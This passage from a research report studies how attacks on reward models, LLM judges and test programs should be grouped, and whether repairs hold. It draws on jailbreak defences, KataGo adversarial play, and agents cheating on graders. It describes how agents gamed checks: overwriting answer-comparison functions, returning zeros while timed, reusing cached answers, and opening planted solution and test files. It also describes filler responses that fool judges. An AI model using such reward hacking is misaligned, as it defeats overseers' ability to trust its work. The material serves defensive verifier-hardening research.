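| Retriever | 1.06 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Reranker | 1.66 | 1.72 | 0.92 |
| Reward model | 2.31 | 1.88 | 1.66 |

On reward models, injection training raised the number of rudimentary edits needed from 97.9 to 163. On rerankers, it lowered the number from 122 to 112, making them slightly easier to attack. Each change went in the same direction at all three training strengths. An analyst might therefore group injection with rudimentary edits after studying only reward models, but would separate them after studying only rerankers.

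We can't conclude that the model's job made the difference. The retriever started from a BERT model with 110 million parameters, the reranker from Qwen3-0.6B and the reward model from Llama 3.2 3B, and the search models also had different training data from the reward model. Any of these differences could explain the results. Training a reranker and a reward model from the same base would be a better test.

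Paraphrase training gives a rough idea of how much edit counts change after almost any additional training. On reward models, it raised the number of rudimentary edits to between 121 and 158, with the largest rise at the weakest setting. Much of the rise to 163 after injection training may therefore have little to do with injection. However, the number increased with the strength of injection training, from 128 to 163 and then 169, which suggests that some of the effect was specific to injection. On rerankers, paraphrase training at medium strength lowered the number to 114, about the same as after injection training.

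The retriever's low value for HotFlip training should also be read with caution. The training raised the number of edits needed for HotFlip swaps on retrievers by only 14%. Since it barely helped against HotFlip itself, its small effect on other attacks is unsurprising.

### The Master-RM repair

The Master-RM-7B verifier gives one row of a cross-repair matrix, with the unpatched Multi-sub RM as the natural control. The patch is the set of opening sentences that Zhao and colleagues added to the training data. A typical one is about having to find the mode, median and average of some donations. Zhao and colleagues kept their ten empty test responses out of the training data. Unlike the symbols among the ten, the English openers still resemble the training sentences.

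On NaturalReasoning, the average false-positive rate fell 88% for the three English openers, from 8.6% to 1.0%, and 85% for the four symbols, from 6.4% to 1.0%. The patch therefore worked almost as well on punctuation, even though it was made entirely of sentences. The three foreign words for "solution" had rates of 0.2% or less before the patch, so those rates could hardly fall. The rate for the Chinese word rose slightly, from 0.0% to 0.3%.

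The patched verifier's rates were also at or near zero on four other benchmarks, but these results reveal little about the patch because Multi-sub RM accepted each of the ten responses at most 0.5% of the time on the same benchmarks. Comparing Master-RM-7B with a general-purpose judge such as GPT-4o would greatly overstate the patch's effect, because most of the difference comes from training that Master-RM-7B and Multi-sub RM both received.

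The patch does not seem to have worked by making the verifier reject more answers of every kind. Agreement with human graders on 500 real responses barely changed, with a kappa of 0.91 for Multi-sub RM and 0.90 for Master-RM-7B. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on VerifyBench, a public test of verifiers, and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on its harder version. These measures combine wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, so the share of correct answers each verifier accepts would be a more direct check.

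Even so, one row is not enough to group the symbols with the openers. A verifier trained to reject bare symbols might still accept openers. The verifier may also have learned a general rule from the 20,000 examples, such as rejecting any response that gives no answer. That rule would stop both kinds of attack even if the unpatched verifier had accepted them for different reasons.

### Broad patches create false groups

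The main mistake in cross-repair is taking a broad patch for a narrow one. A narrow patch changes little beyond the verifier's response to the target attack, while a broad patch changes its response to many kinds of input and so can stop unrelated attacks together.

The simplest broad patch is a stricter threshold. Suppose a reward model accepts any answer that scores above 5. One wrong answer scores 5.4 because it is long, another scores 5.6 because it flatters the grader, and a third scores 7 because it has fake citations. Raising the threshold to 6 stops the first two attacks but not the third. A developer who used this patch against either length or flattery would find 100% cross-repair to the other. The matrix would then be grouping the two attacks by strength, since they have in common only that both barely passed.

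General smoothing has a similar effect. One version averages the scores of several randomly altered copies of an answer. Any attack that depends on an exact sequence of characters will probably fail, whatever weakness it exploits. PGD training is also a kind of smoothing, because it teaches the model not to change its score much when the token vectors move slightly. At medium strength, it increased the number of edits needed by three attacks (rudimentary edits, HotFlip swaps and masked-model swaps) on all three models that Tamber and colleagues tested. This is weak evidence that the three attacks belong in the same group, because nearly every attack that edits a text bit by bit relies on small changes having large effects.

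Deleting the question from a judge's prompt is also a broad patch. On arithmetic problems, it stopped all ten empty responses from fooling Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The results differed for a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the MATH problems.

| Response | With question | Without question | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| a blank space | 23.8 | 0.5 | 98 |
| "." | 19.7 | 0.2 | 99 |
| ":" | 29.6 | 8.7 | 71 |
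| "Thought process:" | 24.2 | 12.1 | 50 |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 27.0 | 16.8 | 38 |
| "Solution" | 31.0 | 22.2 | 28 |
| "Respuesta" ("solution" in Spanish) | 23.2 | 0.1 | >99 |

Here the English openers mostly still worked, but the blank space, the full stop and the Spanish word did not. So a broad patch can separate attacks if it leaves some of them working, but if it stops them all, the analyst learns little about how they are related. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. That would explain why the larger judge accepted almost any filler until the question was removed from its input. If so, the ten attacks share a cause on that judge, but one patch stopping them all is not enough to prove it.

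### Controls for a cross-repair test

Narrow patches are the best protection against this error, although a patch can also be too narrow. A rule that rejects the exact string "Thought process:" would have no effect on a version without the colon, and a matrix built from such rules would put every attack in its own group. A useful patch stops rewordings of the target attack without affecting harmless inputs that resemble it. It also helps to patch the same attack in two ways, for example once with new training data and once with a new instruction in the prompt. If only one of the patches also stops another attack, the link may come from that patch rather than from a weakness the attacks share.

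The analyst should also test every patch on attacks that are probably unrelated to its target. If a patch against padding lowers the success of flattery by 30% and the success of five unrelated attacks by an average of 28%, it shows little specific link between padding and flattery. A control patch, which isn't expected to affect any particular attack, is useful for the same reason. At its weak setting, HotFlip training cut the success of rudimentary edits on reward models from 93.3% to 87.7%, but weak paraphrase training cut it to 86.3%, so the weak setting gives no evidence of a special link between HotFlip swaps and rudimentary edits. The link is much clearer at medium strength, where the success rate was 73.7% after HotFlip training and 92.7% after paraphrase training.

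Another control is to measure how often the patched verifier accepts valid answers. If that rate falls along with the attacks' success rate, the verifier may just have become stricter. To correct for this, the analyst can adjust the threshold after each patch until the verifier accepts the same share of valid answers as before, and then measure how often the attacks succeed.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used a correction of this kind when they tested defences against jailbreaks. Their most effective defence was a guard model that reads each prompt and decides whether to block it. They fine-tuned the guard on a few observed jailbreaks, many imitations written by another language model, and harmless prompts. They then set its threshold so that the system refused harmless prompts as often as before, so the guard probably did not stop jailbreaks just by blocking more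 prompts. However, the harmless prompts for training and for measuring refusals came from the same collection, WildChat. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, the guard may partly have learned to recognise WildChat prompts, so the system could have refused other harmless prompts more often.

Testing several patch strengths helps to distinguish a shared weakness from a side effect. If two attacks exploit the same weakness, both should start to fail as soon as the patch starts to work. If the untargeted attack fails only at the strongest setting, when the verifier also gets worse at judging valid answers, a general change in the verifier is more likely. Testing each of two patches against the other's target also requires patches of similar strength. The medium setting is best for comparing HotFlip and rudimentary training because each reduced its own target attack by 28%.

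### Holding out a whole group

These controls all apply to pairs of attacks. To test a complete grouping, the analyst can train a verifier on every response group except one, then check whether the attacks in the omitted group still work against it.

Suppose twelve attacks form three response groups of four. A "held-out" verifier trains on the eight attacks in groups 1 and 2. A "mixed" verifier trains on eight attacks from all three groups, including two from group 3. The analyst then tests both verifiers on the other two attacks in group 3. If the groups predict what a patch will stop, the mixed verifier should resist these attacks much better. If both verifiers resist them equally well, the patch may be broad, or group 3 may not be separate from the others. If neither resists them, the attacks in group 3 may not belong together. The analyst should repeat the test with each group held out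 in turn, using the same total number of training examples every time.

The groups must come from data collected before the patches, because otherwise the test would be partly circular. Repeating the test with groups based on wording is also worthwhile. If holding out a cluster of similarly worded attacks makes just as much difference, the response profiles have added nothing to what the analyst could learn by reading the attacks.

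The main experiment in *Rapid Response* tests a defence against altered attacks but doesn't hold out a whole group of attacks. Peng and colleagues used six jailbreak strategies and gave the defence at least one example of each. They then tested it on new prompts that used the same strategies and on altered versions of those strategies. For example, a defence given requests written in a Caesar cipher or in ASCII codes was tested on requests in Morse code. With one example per strategy, the fine-tuned guard reduced jailbreak success by 99.6% on the familiar versions and by 93.6% on the altered ones. This is strong evidence that a patch can extend from one version of a strategy to another. But since the defence was given examples of all six strategies, the experiment doesn't show whether a patch against ciphers would help against, say, long prompts full of harmful examples.

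Tamber and colleagues' combined method comes closer, because it trained on rudimentary edits, HotFlip swaps and injections but not on masked-model swaps. On reward models, it cut the success of rudimentary edits from 93.3% to 62.7% and of HotFlip swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%, but the success of masked-model swaps fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%. The training did offer some protection against masked-model swaps, which needed 71% more edits than before, but the other two edit attacks each needed almost three times as many.

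This result suggests that masked-model swaps depend partly on something the other attacks do not use. Caution is needed because the experiment did not hold out a response group. Tamber and colleagues grouped the attacks by how the attacker edits the text, not by how the verifier responds. They also did not train any model directly on masked-model swaps, and such training might have failed to stop them too. Masked-model swaps produce more natural text than the other edits, and some may be reasonable changes that a verifier should not penalise.

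## Whether a repaired group stays repaired when the attacker searches again

A patch can stop every known attack in a response group without removing the weakness they exploit. Suppose a judge gives undeserved credit to answers that cite a source, and its developer trains it on fifty wrong answers with fake journal citations. All fifty may then fail, while a wrong answer that cites a fake court ruling still succeeds. The fifty answers are fixed attacks because nobody changed them after the patch. The answer with the court ruling is a re-optimized attack if someone found it by searching again against the patched judge.

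How effective a patch appears can depend heavily on whether it is tested with fixed or re-optimized attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only with fixed attacks, while Tamber and colleagues re-optimized their attacks.

### How to search again

A thorough test runs two searches against the patched verifier. One starts from the old attack and looks for changes that make it work again. The other starts from scratch, because an attacker that begins with a successful attack may only try variations of it. Running both searches on the unpatched verifier as well, with the same budget, shows how much harder the patch makes it to find a working attack.

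If a search succeeds, the analyst has to decide whether the new attack belongs to the old group. The analyst should compare it with the old attacks on the unpatched verifier and on other variants. Their results on the patched verifier will always differ, whether or not they belong together, because the patch stops the old attacks and the search selected the new one for working there. It also helps to patch a fresh copy of the original verifier against the new attack alone. If that patch is narrow and also stops the old attacks, the old and new attacks probably share a weakness.

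If a new attack also works on the unpatched verifier, it exploits a weakness that existed before the patch. If it works only on the patched version, the patch may have created the weakness, or the search may have tailored the attack to that version. If both searches fail, the weakness may be gone, or the searches may have been too small to find it.

### Attacks on a Go program

The most detailed example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. KataGo is not a verifier, but researchers and its developers took turns attacking and repairing it. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it gets stronger with more "visits", or steps of search, before each move. With enough visits it is far stronger than any human.

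In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attacking programs through repeated games against KataGo. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game. They then barred KataGo from passing while a pass might still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

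A search from scratch against the patched KataGo found an unrelated attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits and 97.3% against the unpatched version, so the patch had not created the weakness.

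In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computation as its original training, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, though in a slightly different way, so the defence had stopped the original attacker without removing the weakness.

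Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later networks. Some of their searches continued from earlier cyclic attacks, and others started from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned to capture rings. That early version could already beat KataGo at a single visit, so these searches did not start entirely from scratch. The table lists the main results from both studies against defended versions of KataGo.

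| KataGo version | Search started from | Exploit found | Attacker's win rate (%) | KataGo's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | original cyclic attack | cyclic | 47 | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | May 2023 cyclic attack | cyclic | 65 | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | early non-cyclic attacker | gift | 91 | 512 |
| May 2024 | May 2023 cyclic attack | cyclic | 56 | 65,536 |
| after nine rounds of repair | previous round's cyclic attack | cyclic | 42 | 65,536 |
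| after nine rounds of repair | early non-cyclic attacker | cyclic | 81 | 512 |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. This is a different exploit, since it involves no ring and a year of training on cyclic positions had not prevented it. The weakness probably existed in KataGo before the researchers found it, because older networks misjudged the same positions when the developer examined them. The attacker itself, however, seems to have been specialised to the December 2023 network.

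The developer added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues soon found another cyclic attack, using a bigger ring, that won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits, so the cyclic weakness had survived again. They do not report a new search for gift attacks against the May network, so these results leave open whether the gift weakness survived too.

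The attack with the bigger ring also shows how cross-repair can mislead when the attack is re-optimized. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of games against the December network and 56% against the May network, so the training between the two had a cross-repair of −60%. The researchers had trained this newer attack to beat the May network, so a low or negative value was likely even if it exploited the same weakness as the older cyclic attack. The −60% therefore doesn't show that the two attacks have nothing in common.

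The last two rows come from a more systematic defence. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained the attacker further against the result, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, but not the ninth, which also beat every earlier version of KataGo. All nine attackers captured rings. The search that started from the early non-cyclic attacker also ended in a ring attack, although it had none to build on. That search used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended network. The defence did help, because this attack won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

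It is less certain whether the cyclic attacks exploit one weakness or several similar ones. People group them by how the games look, which is much like grouping attacks on a verifier by their wording. A human player can defend against several of them by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. But the ring attack that developed from the early non-cyclic attacker needs a different defence, which is to avoid filling the last open point beside one's own stones. KataGo's defence against one shape of ring carried over poorly to others, so KataGo may have learned to handle particular shapes rather than the general rule.

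A repair aimed at a suspected cause failed as well. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, might evaluate large rings poorly. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer instead. After further training, a cyclic attack won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

### Blocking one pattern in a judge

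For language-model judges, the closest experiment is a set of four training runs by Lyu and colleagues. Each repeated an earlier run with the same judge, starting policy and random seed, but added a rule that rejected one of the 14 planted patterns regardless of the judge's verdict.

In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first (the winner). In the other two runs, described earlier, they blocked the previous winner, which moved exploitation to another pattern and delayed it by 10 and 20 steps. Before training, they predicted the winner of each run from each pattern's exposure (its frequency times its acceptance rate). Exposure correctly predicted three of the four winners, while acceptance rate alone predicted none.

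The failed prediction came from a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the judge, where exposure predicted that a pattern imitating a system message would win. The judge accepted that pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary responses, so the pattern earned little more than an average response and never spread. A claim of authority that the answer is correct won instead.

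One might take a replacement exploit for the old one in a new form, but it can appear without any shared mechanism. Blocking a pattern by rule doesn't change the judge, so the judge accepts the replacement exactly as often as before. The replacement wins because its strongest competitor no longer earns rewards. Lyu and colleagues fitted a formula to their earlier runs that predicts when exploitation begins from the exposure *x* of the winning pattern:

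step = exp(5.64 − 1.03 ln *x*)

Exploitation should begin at about step 68 with an exposure of 4, and at about step 91 with an exposure of 3. If these two patterns are the strongest in a run, blocking the stronger one should delay exploitation by about 23 steps, whether or not the two exploit the same weakness.

The replacement doesn't show that the mechanisms are separate either, because the rule may have been too narrow to catch other forms of the same attack. A policy can also switch from exploiting one pattern to exploiting another when no one has patched the verifier. Lyu and colleagues trained four policies that each began with a fairly common pattern and a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. The common pattern spread first in all four, but in three of them the rarer one began to spread 10 to 130 steps later and had replaced it by step 300.

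A cross-repair test that patches the judge itself would be needed to learn whether the two patterns share a weakness. The four runs also used one small policy and patterns planted in advance, so they show how a policy chooses among attacks it already produces, not how it would search for new ones.

### Fifteen rounds of attack and repair

Successive repairs can make a verifier harder to fool even if they don't remove all its weaknesses. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies test programs that check the work of AI agents. These programs are ordinary code, not models, so they aren't verifiers in the sense used in the rest of this report, but agents can still earn full marks from them without doing the task.

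Each test program was first moved into a separate environment that the agent could not edit. One language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then searched for ways to cheat, and a second copy of it repaired the test program after each success. A repair counted only if known honest solutions still passed and a new attempt at an honest solution succeeded. The next search attacked the repaired version, and this cycle ran for up to 15 rounds. To evaluate the results, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, tried three times to cheat on each of 102 command-line tasks, with access to the test program's source code.

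| Rounds | Attempts that succeeded (%) | Tasks cheated at least once (%) | Honest attempts that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1 | 99.0 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 76.8 | 84.3 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 79.4 | 91.8 |
| 10 | 67.0 | 74.5 | 91.5 |
| 15 | 63.1 | 71.6 | 91.2 |

More than half the improvement came in the first two rounds, and most tasks remained open to cheating after the last round. The loop could stop early on a task after three failed attempts to cheat, but this shows only that the weaker model had stopped finding new ways to cheat.

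The move to a separate environment already worked much better against known attacks than against freshly designed ones. It cut Claude Opus 5's success from 95.4% to 18.3% when the model had descriptions of eight published exploits but no source code, and only from 99.3% to 96.1% when it had the source code but no descriptions. Some of the first drop probably happened because the descriptions had become bad advice, since the model succeeded more often, 30.1% of the time, with neither descriptions nor source code.

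Zeng and colleagues also collected up to 15 successful attacks on the original separated version and repaired it once. With checks on honest solutions, attacks on the repaired version still succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% after the repeated rounds. Without those checks, attacks succeeded 72.5% of the time, but only 83.0% of honest attempts passed. Searching again after each repair therefore seems worthwhile, although the repeated rounds cost about six times as much, and some of their advantage may come from the extra computation.

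In one programming task, an attack disabled a function that compared the submitted answer with the correct one. The repair added a replacement function, and the next attack overwrote that too. Both attacks worked because the submission's code could alter the function that checked it, so the first repair had left the weakness in place. The next repair removed it by writing the comparisons directly into the tests.

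The other task asked for a fast program to average large tables of numbers. One attack returned correct results when the test program was checking them and zeros when it was measuring speed. After a repair that also checked the timed results, the next attack calculated the right answer once and reused it, which worked because every timed run had the same input. Both attacks avoided the work during timing, but they probably exploited separate weaknesses, because checking the timed results did not stop the second attack and changing the inputs alone would not have stopped the first.

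### Groups that the attacker never tries

Searching again shows little about whether a group stays repaired if the attacker has stopped producing attacks like those in it. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to write jailbreaks and another to refuse them, training them in turn for 12 rounds. The attacker earned a reward only for success. In three runs with different random seeds, the share of requests for which its first attempt beat the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Its attacks on the same request also became more alike, with the average distance between their text embeddings falling by 37% to 39%.

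The attacks had grown longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the fall was smaller, between 28% and 32%. Fictional and hypothetical framings also rose from 14.4% of successes in the first three batches of training attacks to 63.2% in the last three, while disguised requests and claims of authority almost disappeared. The strategy labels come from the same embeddings. The defender was also learning, so some strategies may have declined because they no longer worked.

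Tava did not test the defender on strategies that the attacker had abandoned, and attacks with similar embeddings do not necessarily share a weakness. Still, an attack that the attacker never produces has zero exposure, so no repair will target it, even if the verifier would accept it every time. Each of Tava's runs produced 36,864 training attacks. If a strategy appeared once in 100,000 attacks on average, and training did not change that rate, a run would have a 69% chance of never including it.

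Starting several searches from different points reduces this risk. KataGo's nine successive attackers all captured rings, and the gift attack came from a search that began before the attacker had learned to capture rings. Changing the random seed can also help. By the end of Tava's training, hypothetical framings made up 79% of one attacker's successes but only 32% of another's.

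## Testing the grouping where the true cause is known

Nobody has a list of the true faults in a learned verifier, so an analyst who sorts thirty attacks into five groups can't look up whether the verifier has five weaknesses. A stronger judge can't replace that list, because a second opinion on a score wouldn't identify the fault behind it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which compares a training judge with a stronger one, also cautions that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". To find out how often a grouping method is wrong, we have to test it where the causes are known. One option is ordinary software, where a programmer's fix for a bug shows which crashes the bug was causing. Another is a system in which researchers planted the faults.

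### Sorting software crashes

A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of slightly altered inputs and saves the ones that make it crash. One bug can cause thousands of these crashes. For example, if a program fails on any input that is too long, inputs with very different contents can trigger the same bug. Developers want one example per bug, so they face much the same problem as an analyst who wants one example per weakness in a verifier.

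Two shortcuts for grouping crashes are common. Stack hashing groups them by the call stack, the chain of functions running when the program crashed, and usually uses only the last few functions. Coverage grouping compares which parts of the code ran. AFL, a popular fuzzer, counts a crash as new if the run made a jump between blocks of code that no earlier crash had made, or skipped a jump that all earlier crashes had made. Both shortcuts use the program's behaviour instead of the input's wording, so they are closer to response profiles than to text clustering. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) combines program behaviour with text clustering by clustering text embeddings of the data from each crash.

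Behaviour can also mislead, because some crashes happen far from the code that caused them, as the survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) points out. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a faulty function corrupts a piece of text and passes it to a second function, which passes it to a third, which crashes. If two parts of the program call the faulty function, a hash of the last five functions in the call stack counts two bugs, while a hash of the last three correctly counts one. A hash of the last two would group this bug with any other that corrupts text before the same two functions handle it. The number of functions in the hash works like the height at which an analyst cuts a clustering tree, and no single choice suits every bug.

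### Nine bugs behind 57,000 crashes

Klees and colleagues measured these errors on cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes names in compiled C++ programs. They ran AFL and a faster variant, AFLFast, which together saved 57,142 crashing inputs that were distinct under AFL's coverage rule. Developers had kept fixing cxxfilt for years after the version tested, so the researchers built 812 later versions and ran every input on all of them. When an input stopped crashing after a particular code change, they attributed the crash to the bug that the change fixed. They also read each of these changes to check that it fixed only one bug, and had to split one into five.

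Nine fixes accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs, so the coverage rule had counted each bug more than 6,000 times on average. Stack hashing did better, producing 595 hashes for the nine bugs, or 66 per bug. Both figures combine many 24-hour runs, which exaggerates the problem because the coverage rule starts over in each run. Within one run, a bug might still produce 500 crashes with distinct coverage and 46 stack hashes, which is far too many.

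The table shows six of the nine bugs.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes that other crashes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Over-counting wastes a developer's time, but merging can hide a bug. About 16% of the hashes came from more than one bug. Bug G caused only two crashes, and both shared their hashes with crashes from other bugs, so a developer who kept one crash per hash could have discarded both. *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) also reports that both shortcuts inflate the bug count and merge unrelated bugs.

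The bad counts also exaggerated the difference between the two fuzzers. AFLFast found many more coverage-distinct crashes than AFL, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰). It found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not significant (*p* = 0.066). Counting clusters could similarly exaggerate the difference between two ways of searching for attacks.

Three of the bugs caused 98% of the crashes. Every run found those three, but none found all nine. Attacks on a verifier may be just as unevenly distributed, so even a large collection could contain very few examples of most weaknesses. This evidence comes from one program, though, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether other programs show the same pattern.

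### Grouping crashes by the patch that stops them

Klees and colleagues could use the developers' own fixes, but those don't exist yet when someone is sorting new crashes. van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues (2018), in *Semantic Crash Bucketing*, therefore generate rough patches automatically and use them only for sorting. Ideally, a bug's patch stops every crash that bug causes and no others.

Most of the bugs they studied were null dereferences, in which a program tries to follow a pointer that points nowhere. For these, the procedure is:

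1. Run the program on one crashing input in a debugger and find the empty pointer.
2. Just before the point of the crash, insert a check that exits the program if the pointer is empty.
3. Rebuild the program and confirm that the input no longer crashes it.
4. Run all the other crashing inputs on the patched program, and put those that no longer crash it in the same group.
5. Go back to the original program and repeat with one of the remaining crashes.

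These patches do not correct the programmer's mistake. In SQLite, a database program, one pointer was empty because the code had ignored an earlier error. The developers fixed the bug by checking for that error, while the automatic patch makes the program exit just before it would use the empty pointer. Both patches stopped the same crashes. So a patch can sort crashes correctly without removing their root cause, if it stops all the crashes from that cause and no others.

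A patch that made the program exit at the start would stop every crash and so put every bug in one group. The researchers had to avoid a milder form of this error with buffer overflows, in which a program copies too much data into a fixed space. Exiting before the risky copy would also have stopped unrelated crashes later in the program, so their patch copies a single byte and lets the program continue.

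The researchers tested the method on 21 bugs in six programs, using the developers' fixes as the correct answer. For 19 of the bugs, the automatic patches sorted the crashes exactly as the real fixes did. AFL's own sorting left 754 duplicate reports, and that of Honggfuzz, another fuzzer, left 1,037. The automatic patches left one and two, respectively. Two bugs produced 915 of Honggfuzz's duplicates, so the improvement was less general than these totals suggest. The researchers generated the crashes for each bug by altering one known crashing input, so the crashes were probably more alike than those from ordinary fuzzing.

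The result on merging matters more for attacks on verifiers, because a merged group can hide a weakness. Among the 12 bugs in SQLite and the four in w3m, a text-based web browser, no automatic patch for one bug hid another. The researchers could not test this on the remaining five bugs, because they studied only one bug in each of those program versions.

*FuzzerAid* (Joshy and Le, 2022) keeps the fault instead of removing it, and cuts the program down to the statements needed to reproduce one crash. It then runs the other crashing inputs on this reduced program and groups those that still crash it. On 3,020 crashes from 15 bugs, it placed 99.1% correctly and put none in the wrong bug's group. It produced 17 groups, or 19 including two that the paper counts separately, while the best existing method produced 40.

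### When the patch is too broad or too narrow

Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHISLAND*, use patches both to repair programs and to sort crashes. They built their system for the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in which automated systems found and patched vulnerabilities without human help. When a crash arrives, the system tests the crash against every patch it has already made. If a patch stops the crash, the system discards the crash as a duplicate. Otherwise, language-model agents write a new patch, and the system tests that patch on the crashes still in the queue.

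This assumes that a correct patch for a bug will stop all its duplicates. But the system cannot check that a patch is correct, only that the patched program builds, no longer crashes on the given input and passes the available tests. Kim and colleagues call a patch that passes these checks "plausible".

A plausible patch can be far too broad. One program crashed while parsing data, and the system's patch caught the error at the top level and returned nothing. The fault was still in the parser, and any other fault that raised the same error there would now look like a duplicate. If a patch is too narrow, the crashes it misses look like a new bug. The system partly corrects for narrow patches by trying each new patch on the crashes behind the earlier ones. If the new patch stops those crashes too, the system merges the two patches. But this check favours broad patches, and Kim and colleagues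 acknowledge the risk of a "superman patch" that fixes several separate problems.

After the competition, Kim and colleagues matched 99 of their 122 crashing inputs to 33 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. The system had made 28 plausible patches for these vulnerabilities, and manual inspection found only one to be wrong. For vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted, 10 of 14 plausible patches were wrong, which Kim and colleagues attribute to a lack of tests. For a verifier, the equivalent of these tests is a set of valid answers that it must still accept after the patch. These results suggest that the set should cover every kind of answer the patch might affect.

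A wrong patch can still produce a correct group. The wrong patches removed three inputs as duplicates, and all three were duplicates. However, 17 inputs from two vulnerabilities stayed unsorted because the system failed to patch either one, so an analyst who groups by patches will also have some ungrouped inputs.

One of the correct patches raised a harder problem, which was how to count the vulnerabilities it fixed. A parser in shadowsocks-libev, a networking tool, could read past the end of its input when it checked for the words "true", "false" or "null". The crash had revealed only the flaw for "true", but the patch fixed all three. The organisers had counted three vulnerabilities, while grouping by patch gives one. Kim and colleagues call deciding when vulnerabilities are equivalent "extremely subjective", and I see no fact about the program that would settle it. There could also be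 no fact that settles whether a judge that trusts both fake journal citations and fake court rulings has one flaw or two.

### What does not carry over to verifiers

A programmer can fix a bug by changing particular lines of code and leaving the rest alone. Retraining changes weights throughout a network, so even training aimed at one attack can alter the verifier's response to unrelated ones. Klees and colleagues found a small version of this problem in software, where four inputs stopped crashing cxxfilt after changes with no visible connection to the crash. They could set these inputs aside because they could read the code. An analyst cannot read a verifier's weights in the same way, and such side effects are probably much more common with retraining.

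Adding an instruction to the verifier's prompt is the closest equivalent to inserting a line of code. It doesn't change the weights, but it may influence every verdict. A rule outside the verifier is more local but often too narrow.

A patch to a verifier can also partly work, whereas a patched program either crashes on an input or doesn't. If a patch lowers an attack's false-positive rate from 60% to 25%, for example, the analyst has to decide whether that counts as stopping the attack.

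Finally, van Tonder and colleagues found that a crashing input typically triggers only one bug. When an input triggers two, patching only one of them doesn't stop the crash, and they suggest putting such inputs in a separate group. These mixed cases are likely to be more common with AI judges, because an attack can easily combine padding, confidence and fake citations. For all these reasons, an analyst should probably expect higher error rates with a learned verifier than with software.

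### Planting the faults

Software researchers also create known causes by planting bugs. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) put 118 real, previously fixed bugs back into seven programs and gave each bug a detector that reports when an input triggers it. LAVA-M, an earlier collection they criticise, contains 2,265 artificial bugs of one simple type, so a method could group them perfectly and still fail on real bugs.

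Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted two ways to cheat in 89 command-line tasks for AI agents. They added a folder containing the task's solution and the tests used to grade it, with a note saying not to explore the folder. File monitors recorded every time an agent opened the planted files. These records don't depend on anyone's judgement, but they miss any other form of cheating, so the measured rates are minimums.

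With no warning against cheating, GPT-5.6-Sol opened planted files in 30 of 87 runs. It read the tests in all 30 and the solution in 22, so most of these runs belong to both categories. Dividing them into two separate groups would misdescribe them, even though the researchers know exactly what happened. The graders in these tasks are test programs, not learned verifiers, but the same difficulty would also affect a test of attack groups.

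Results on planted faults may not generalise to other faults either. Roth and colleagues tested four models on both their own benchmark and ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by violating the task's specification. GLM-5.2 cheated the least of the four on ImpossibleBench but the most on their benchmark.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted faults in a language-model judge, which is closer to what a test of response groups needs. Their judge scores responses against a rubric, meaning a list of criteria. A second judge looks for one chosen feature and adds a bonus when it finds it:

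training reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × *b*

Here *b* is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response itself. The researchers trained a small policy with each feature on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health.

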